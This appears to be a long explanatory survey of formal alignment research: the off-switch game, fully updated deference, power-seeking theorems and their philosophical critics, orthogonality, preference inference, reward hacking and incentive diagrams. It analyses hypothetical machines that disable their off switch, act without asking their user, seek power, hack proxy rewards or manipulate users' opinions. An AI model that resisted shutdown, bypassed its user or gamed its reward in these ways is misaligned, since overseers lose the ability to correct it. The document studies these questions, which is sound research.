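Carey accepts that no button can work if everything else has failed. But he argues that safety should depend on one small module whose code people can verify, rather than on a correct model of everything a person might want. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system as an assistance game, so he is arguing for an addition to the Berkeley approach rather than refuting it.

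### A machine that has learned all it can

The best-known objection is that a machine defers only while it has something left to learn about human wishes. *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the standard version on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment ideas without formal peer review.

In its example, a machine thinks that any of three utility functions might be the true one. It starts to maximize one of them, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that it must have picked the wrong one, which leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a compromise between those two would score 40 whichever is true, and that people, who know which is true, would score 60 if the machine shut down and let them act instead. Shutting down would then be better than compromising, but the machine would do better still if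 it could avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which function was true and then score 90.

The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. If the robot can disable the switch and then find out whether U is +60 or −40 without losing anything, this plan is worth 30. That is the same as waiting for a human who never makes mistakes, and better than waiting for one who sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that the human is the only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn and then decide. The objection doesn't contradict their theorem, because the game ends before the robot can learn in any other way.

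Convincing the machine that it can't learn any more about which function is true would not solve the problem. The machine defers only because it believes that people act on the true function, and if they do, it can learn about that function by watching them. If nothing it could observe would settle the matter, it would maximize the average of the remaining candidates and have no reason to defer to anyone.

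The obvious reply is that a machine that has learned what people want, and acts on it, doesn't need an off switch. Arbital's page accepts this. If anyone knew how to set up a machine's initial beliefs so that it reliably learned human values, most of the problem would be solved. The disagreement is about whether anyone can do that. People who doubt it want corrigibility as a safeguard in case the machine learns the wrong values, and uncertainty stops providing that safeguard once the machine has learned them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only which colour humanity likes best.

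The objection is informal, and its practical importance depends on how well a machine could learn about people without their cooperation. But nobody has removed the condition it points to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists three requirements for deference: the machine must be properly uncertain, the human's interventions must be informative, and the machine must have no other way to get the same information.

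Some recent work doesn't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five conditions from 2015, with an extension for the condition about building other agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the machine's objectives so that it waits for people even when maximizing reward alone would lead it to act.

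### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption while working at CHAI. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Her assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

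| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. If the assistant instead runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75, because the one serious failure, running version 2.0 code on a version 1.0 system, still never happens. So even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals, under the best policy the assistant acts without asking her half the time.

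Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, in that there is always an optimal policy in which the machine waits every time. If the machine knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine wait less. In a variant with three versions of her system, the machine always waits when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it asks before running one kind of code and runs the other without asking. Part of the reason is that asking also tells her which kind of code it has, which is more useful to her when she knows her exact version.

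Letting the human and the assistant exchange a limited number of messages doesn't reliably help either. In some games, allowing one extra message changes the assistant's optimal behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the assistant can tell the human everything it observes, always waiting is optimal again.

By definition, these policies earn the user the most reward on average, so it isn't obvious that bypassing her is bad. Garber and colleagues reply that a reward function may leave out some things people want, possibly including staying in control. They also assume in their model that asking her doesn't reduce the reward. In the example with +60 and −40, the robot would stop asking even a perfect human if each interruption reduced the reward by more than 20 points.

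### What MIRI and the forums contributed

The Berkeley group took the problem partly from MIRI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as similar in spirit to Soares and colleagues' shutdown problem. But they also quote a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" to keep machines in check, and their main proof is an old argument from decision theory. This is good evidence that MIRI prompted the model, but much weaker evidence that no university would have produced one otherwise.

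Websites without peer review contributed mainly criticism. *Corrigibility* and Carey's paper both appeared at academic meetings. The Berkeley researchers had already published the core of the fully updated deference objection, though Arbital developed it much further. University researchers used this criticism. Garber and colleagues cite the Arbital page and a 2022 LessWrong post in which Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if human feedback is free. The Australian Research Council partly funded the paper by Wängberg and colleagues, which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported.

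## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what do they leave open?

The coffee robot gained by disabling its off switch because of its particular reward function. It would be more worrying if most reward functions had this effect, because then a robot could resist its owner without anyone having made an unusual mistake. Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. All five authors were at American universities, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

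### Power as average value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and illustrate it with a small map. The agent starts at a junction, where it can enter a dead end, turn left or turn right. In the dead end it stays in one state forever, like a machine after a permanent shutdown. Left and right each lead to a pair of states, one upper and one lower, with no way back to the junction. On the right, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. On the left, it can move between them but can stay only in the lower one.

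To measure the power of a state, they ask how well an agent would do from there if it had a random reward function and acted optimally. If V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s, then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

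Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the dead end the agent gets the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. From the lower right state the agent can go to the better of two states and stay there. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

The lower left state comes in between. Call its reward x and the upper state's reward y. If x is larger, the agent stays put and gets x at every step. If y is larger, it alternates and gets y, x, y, x and so on, which after discounting is worth (y + γx)/(1 + γ) per step. Both cases fit the formula (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). Since max(x, y) averages 2/3 and x averages 1/2, the state's POWER is

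(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

When γ is 0.5, this is about 0.61. It falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because an agent that gives later steps more weight loses more by having the upper state only every other time.

### Counting reward functions

These numbers depend on which reward functions one considers likely. If one is sure that the agent gets reward only in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER on the map. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that would hold for any starting reward function. They take a reward function, list every function that can be made by reassigning its values among the states, and count how many favour each option. They call this list the orbit of the reward function, and "most" in their theorems means most of an orbit.

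*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up paper by Turner and Tadepalli at NeurIPS 2022, gives the simple example of a Pac-Man game with three possible endings. The player can run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Values of 10, 5 and 0 points can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so most assignments favour staying alive.

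On the map, turning right is better than turning left in the same sense. The right side contains a relabelled copy of the left, because every route the agent can take on the left has a matching route on the right. The right side also has a route with no match on the left: going to the upper state and staying there.

If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better, because the right side now offers everything the left side offered before, and the left side offers no more than the right side did. A second swap would restore the original rewards, so each function that favours left is paired with a different one that favours right. Therefore, whatever reward values one starts with, the functions that favour left never outnumber those that favour right.

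It can lose, because both functions in a pair may favour right. Suppose the upper right state is worth 4, the upper left state is worth 3 and every other state is worth 0. In the long run, the agent averages 4 on the right and 1.5 on the left. If the values of the two upper states are swapped, it averages 3 on the right and 2 on the left.

This argument works for any discount factor, but it requires one region to contain an exact copy of another, and Turner and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to satisfy. Their main theorem covers an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Finite delays and losses don't change that average, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. The theorem shows that if one set of these final states contains a copy of another, then by the same kind of count the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

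Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay for good, then across all the ways of reassigning a reward function's values among states, avoiding shutdown is optimal at least as often as shutting down, and for some reward functions it is optimal more often. In the full game of Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

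The theorem implies that an agent tends not to stay for ever in a state where it could get stuck, but the agent may still pass through that state. For example, a robot may stop in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave afterwards, so it can avoid staying shut down only by avoiding shutdown altogether.

### The limits of the 2021 theorems

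Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their models have a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in, whereas real agents see only part of their surroundings. The theorems also concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Measuring power by the best possible policy can give strange results. As they point out, one possible policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery.

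An optimal agent doesn't always move to the state with more POWER either. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3, but going north is best for only a third of random reward functions. POWER is an average, so a state can score highly because it is very good for a few goals, even if going there is a detour for the others.

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. They only conjecture in the paper that such agents will also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. As an example, they recall that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

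The count also gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, which isn't how people choose reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good ones, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. But a particular reward function can easily be in the minority. They suggest that optimal agents will tend not to break a vase straight away because this reduces their options, yet the coffee robot broke one because its owner had given it a reward function about coffee.

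### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that always picks the ending with the most points is retargetable from death to fruit, because if death has the most points, swapping its points with the cherry's makes the agent pick the cherry. An agent with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 is also retargetable if it chooses death only when the dial is at 1, but not if it chooses death at every setting.

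The theorems prove that the strength of the tendency depends on how many ways there are to redirect the agent. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be changed in n ways to lead to the larger set, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as lead to the smaller one. In the example with two kinds of fruit, n is 2, which matches the count of four to two.

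Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to get out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't make it leave. A better algorithm might stay in the first room if a key is worth more than a sword, and leave to fetch the sword if the sword is worth more. From cases like this, they speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will therefore produce more agents that seek power. In their view, the agents of 2022 posed no danger of this kind because they weren't skilled enough to resist their designers.

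The result depends on whether the settings give value to moves or to final outcomes. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the settings give a value to each move, then under most settings the player makes one of the other four moves and dies. If they give a value to each final outcome, then under most settings the player climbs down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli are more concerned about machines whose settings give value to outcomes, which are also more useful.

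By then Turner had reservations about treating reward as a trained agent's goal. In a footnote, he and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" loosely and cite his 2022 forum essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. As they summarize it, reward changes a network during training and so affects its later behavior, but doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward in situations unlike its training. This seriously limits the 2021 theorems, which describe the best policy for a reward function, because a trained agent might neither have such a policy nor pursue reward.

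The 2022 theorem avoids part of the problem because the reward function can be a setting of the training process instead of the agent's goal. The theorem requires only that changing the rewards in training would redirect the resulting agent. Turner and Tadepalli think different rewards would give agents different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities, but they call this speculation.

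Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two DeepMind researchers, try to take training into account more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far end could have learned to get the coin or to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran to the end and ignored the coin. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

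They then suppose that the agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. In their model, it collects the reward for shutting down only once but can return repeatedly to some of the other states. Let n be the number of states it could return to often enough to count. If the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of these n states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them makes carrying on the better choice, and the new goal fits the training equally well because none of these states occurred in training. So each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% if there are nine such states.

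To get this result, Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. If continuing could bring negative rewards, shutting down would be the better choice under many more goals. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The least supported assumption is that the agent learns a single goal and that training is equally likely to select any goal in the compatible set. They list all of these assumptions for future work to test or relax.

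### Thorstad's objections

Academic philosophers have made the most detailed criticism of the power-seeking theorems. They generally accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about real machines.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that "power is useful for many goals" is a much weaker claim than "many agents will pursue power". Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

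His first objection is that Turner and colleagues proved a different premise. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a machine would try. Their definition of power doesn't show this either, because an agent can improve its position for a benign purpose, such as saving whales. The theorems still matter because people want a working off switch long before they have reason to fear a takeover, and a tendency to resist shutdown would be a problem for corrigibility whatever the machine's aims.

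In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the map's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right of the map, so by the same theorem most reward functions now favour going there.

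If that is a correct prediction about real agents, designers could make them safe by building a Dreamland. If it isn't, that is presumably because a sensible agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about the same. But then we can't infer how attractive a region is from the number of states in it, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state fails too.

This is a strong objection to counting states without asking what they represent. The Montezuma's Revenge example shows the same problem, since the count favours death or survival depending on whether one counts moves or outcomes. A defender can reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that would matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the goals machines are likely to have, and the theorems don't prove it.

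The third objection is that the reassigned rewards are relevant only if the agent's training could easily have produced them. Suppose an agent on the map values shutdown at 3, the two states on the left at 2 each and the two on the right at 1 each. It will shut itself down. Most ways of reassigning these values among the states would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has.

Thorstad gives a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her, but it isn't mere luck that they aren't. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that a crime comes out on top, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

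Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer, because they rearrange the rewards of only those states that the agent never met in training. But they still treat all the remaining goals as equally likely, an assumption Thorstad questions with his example. He expects systems to generalize more like people as they become more capable and train on more varied data. In support, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

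This shows that the model understood what people want, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act. A model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and still pursue something else when it can act, just as the CoinRun agent appeared to pursue the coin until someone moved it. Whether unintended goals are likely enough to matter depends on how training generalizes. Counting reward functions and questioning a chatbot can't settle that.

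### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who chooses rationally. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy her desires. He then looks for choices she would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest.

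He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, improving her own mind, developing technology or acquiring resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list.

A made-up example shows how the first bias arises. Suppose Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the three options were equally likely to be best, the coin toss would be best a third of the time. It is best only 7 times in 24, or about 29%, because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number.

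The bias towards later choices is closest to what Turner and colleagues proved, and has a similar explanation. An early move that keeps more choices open is part of more possible plans, any of which could turn out to be the best. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards power, because having more choices needn't mean having more resources or a better chance of survival. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

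The biases can also conflict. A move that keeps more choices open may make the outcome harder to predict, which counts against it. Gallow told a reader of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* that he had "no idea" which bias would outweigh the other in the decision they were discussing.

Gallow also separates the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would delay the milk. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about Sia's desires.

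The weakest point of Gallow's model is that it treats the value of each possible world as independent of the others. An agent that wants paperclips would presumably give similar values to two worlds with nearly the same number of paperclips, and a resource that helps in one would help in the other. Gallow accepts that his method of assigning probabilities to desires is the natural place to object, but he asks critics to propose a better method. That is a fair request, and it applies equally to people who claim that "most" goals lead to power-seeking.

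*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which disputes even the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepted. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers accounts based on raising the goal's probability and accounts based on fit, and casts doubt on whether either kind supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

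### A narrower claim about power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a partial defence. He notes that the earlier theorems made strong assumptions about the agent's goals or its situation. Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent adds up discounted rewards. In a 2016 workshop paper, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divided the world into regions and fixed the rules by which resources in one period produce more in the next. Tarsney assumes only that an agent maximizes expected utility, faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and has a random utility function that is equally likely to favour any outcome. He excludes only utility functions that value every outcome equally.

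He describes an agent's power by the lotteries available to it, meaning all the ways it could spread probability over the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer the larger set, because it can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

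Survival is nearly always an example. A machine that stays on can, roughly speaking, do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, and it usually has many other options. Free information is another example, because the machine can always ignore what it learns.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary, but replies that they matter for behaviour, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to get there.

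Choices like these are rare, since most real actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also allows relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do. This lets him compare more positions, but the conclusions are weaker. In one of his examples, the lower branch of a tree offers a relabelled copy of everything on the upper branch and more, yet a random agent still chooses the lower branch only half the time.

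He also proved that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one of them a probability of 1/2 and each of the rest 1/6.

An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding the bad outcome, to the second, where it would face that outcome 1 time in 6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. Predicting an agent's choice therefore requires knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

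The problem disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a real chance of getting it would be tempted to try under most goals, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. Among many rivals of similar strength, seeking power carries risks and rules out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet life, so the theory predicts much less.

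This claim avoids the Dreamland problem because it doesn't depend on counting the states in a region. It also allows for Gallow's point about costs. But it doesn't answer Thorstad's third objection, because Tarsney acknowledges that he gives no argument that the goals of real machines will be anything like random. He thinks machines may predictably have goals that make them disinclined to seek power, or goals close enough to human values that their power would do no harm.

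The theorems also leave open whether a machine that seeks power would take it from people. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't give way, he expects one agent's gain in power to at least partly reduce the others' power, but neither he nor Turner and colleagues have worked out formally when one agent's pursuit of power disempowers the others.

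## What alignment theory came from Oxford?

The argument that Turner and colleagues turned into theorems came from Oxford. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, set out that argument and a thesis about how intelligence relates to goals. Later Oxford authors and their collaborators worked on narrower problems that allow proofs, such as whether a machine can learn what people want by watching them.

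### Any goal, but similar means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. The thesis would be false if intelligence also included wanting the right things.

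One objection is that a very intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would answer this, but Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan very well without forming such beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

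Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only what is possible. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show which goals machines are likely to have.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This makes the thesis useful when we know almost nothing about a machine's goals. Among these means, Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Stephen Omohundro had published the underlying idea in 2008.

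Each item holds only under certain conditions. A machine has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and it could advance that goal by still existing then. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any one copy. An agent whose goals others could inspect might even change them, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others would trust it. More intelligence is not always worth having either. The sea squirt larva, for example, attaches itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

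The case for acquiring unlimited resources needs the most assumptions, including technology that makes expansion easy and no rivals of similar strength. Under those conditions, even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the machine had no other use for the resources, it would have no reason to stop.

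Gallow and Thorstad dispute Bostrom's inference that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals would help them achieve their final goals. Bostrom makes this inference with the single word "implying". His exceptions show he knew that pursuing these goals can have drawbacks, but he has no method for working out when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

### One habit, three explanations

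People make mistakes, so a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning has to work out both what its owner wants and how good she is at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't determine both from her behaviour alone. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2018.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. If her policy is π, the robot is looking for a pair with p(R) = π. Suppose the robot's owner always takes the long way round the vase. Here are three pairs that fit:

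| Type of person | Reward for the long way | Reward for the short cut | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the long way whatever the rewards are |

These explanations predict the same behaviour but call for different help. If the robot infers that its owner is rational, it should go round the vase too. If it infers that she is anti-rational, it should take the short cut, because that is what she really wants. If it infers that she is indifferent, either route is fine.

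The same trick works for any policy, because one can always give 1 point to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows her whole policy, and the explanations still fit equally well. The robot also has no safe policy, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

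Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity using Occam's razor, choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Whichever fitting pair has the shortest program, a few more lines are enough to apply p to R and get the policy π, and a few more turn π into any of the pairs in the table. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Any sensible account of what she wants can also be changed into one in which she wants the exact opposite and plans the opposite way, and this adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

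The true explanation is probably much longer because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include facts like that. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true explanation could have the shortest program.

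The robot can't simply adopt its owner's view of which of her choices are mistakes, because people change their minds about this. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about a well-known puzzle of choice, some participants revised their view of which answer was rational.

So the robot needs some assumption about people that it can't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think people must share some, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. The Berkeley models also make such assumptions, for example that a designer is more likely to write a reward function that works well in training. Those assumptions may well be good, but a robot with bad ones could still predict its owner's behaviour perfectly.

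### When is a proxy safe to maximize?

A machine can also go wrong by maximizing a designer's proxy for the true reward function. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues offered what they call its first formal definition in their 2022 NeurIPS paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

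Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its value under the proxy. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no two policies are related in this way, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

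Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although she would prefer the two rooms. This proxy and her true reward function are therefore a hackable pair. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the room she left out is never worth more than a room she included.

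That changes if the robot can act at random. If it tosses a coin each day and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, this policy is worth 0.5 under either function. Cleaning only the kitchen every day is worth 0 under the proxy but 1 under the owner's function, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this happens in every Markov decision process. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. One can therefore picture policies as points on a map and a reward function as an even slope over it. If two slopes face different ways, then from any point not on the map's edge, one can take a step that goes up one slope and down the other.

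There are only two exceptions, which are when one function values all policies equally and when both functions rank all policies identically. Therefore, unless the true reward function values all policies equally, a proxy that is safe over all policies either gives no guidance or ranks them exactly as the true function does.

The result still holds even if we consider only policies that come close to maximizing the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. It doesn't hold when there are only finitely many policies, as with a cleaning robot that never acts at random. As long as at least two of those policies really differ, every reward function can then be paired with another that is unhackable with respect to it and ranks the policies differently without valuing them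 all equally. One can find this second function by gradually changing the first until two policies of different value become equal, and stopping before their order reverses.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. The proxy for a dishwashing robot counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to hacking. When Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies for several environments, agents hacked them in five of nine settings.

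Even so, the theorem counts against the idea that one can give a machine a reward function for a narrow task and leave out wider human values, because the narrow function is hackable when judged by those values. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned reward functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before deploying it.

Later researchers loosened the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. It defines hacking as when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its repair method rules out hacking. Under the 2022 definition, almost no imperfect proxy could have such a guarantee.

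### Reading incentives from a diagram

Before building a system, designers may also want to know what it would have a reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, AAAI 2021) shows how to work this out from a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision, and another is its utility, the number it tries to maximize.

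Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and gets its utility from clicks. The arrows connect five nodes:

- The user's original opinions affect the system's model of them, which informs its choice of posts.
- The original opinions and the posts both affect the opinions the user has later.
- The posts and the later opinions both affect the number of clicks.

The arrows leading from the posts to the clicks show the system's incentives. One route is direct, and another goes through the user's later opinions, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the system would benefit if it could choose them, but it has no incentive to try because no arrow leads back to them from the posts.

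Everitt and colleagues proved that if no route in the diagram leads from the decision through a variable to the utility, the system has no incentive to control that variable, whatever numbers describe the effects. If there is such a route, the system would have that incentive under at least some choices of numbers. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't show by itself that a particular system has one.

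The designers can remove the incentive by training a separate model to predict which posts the user would click on with their original opinions, then rewarding the system for those predicted clicks. The posts can still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The remedy fails if the predictions include the effects of earlier posts. Designers could try to prevent this by training the model on posts offered one at a time.

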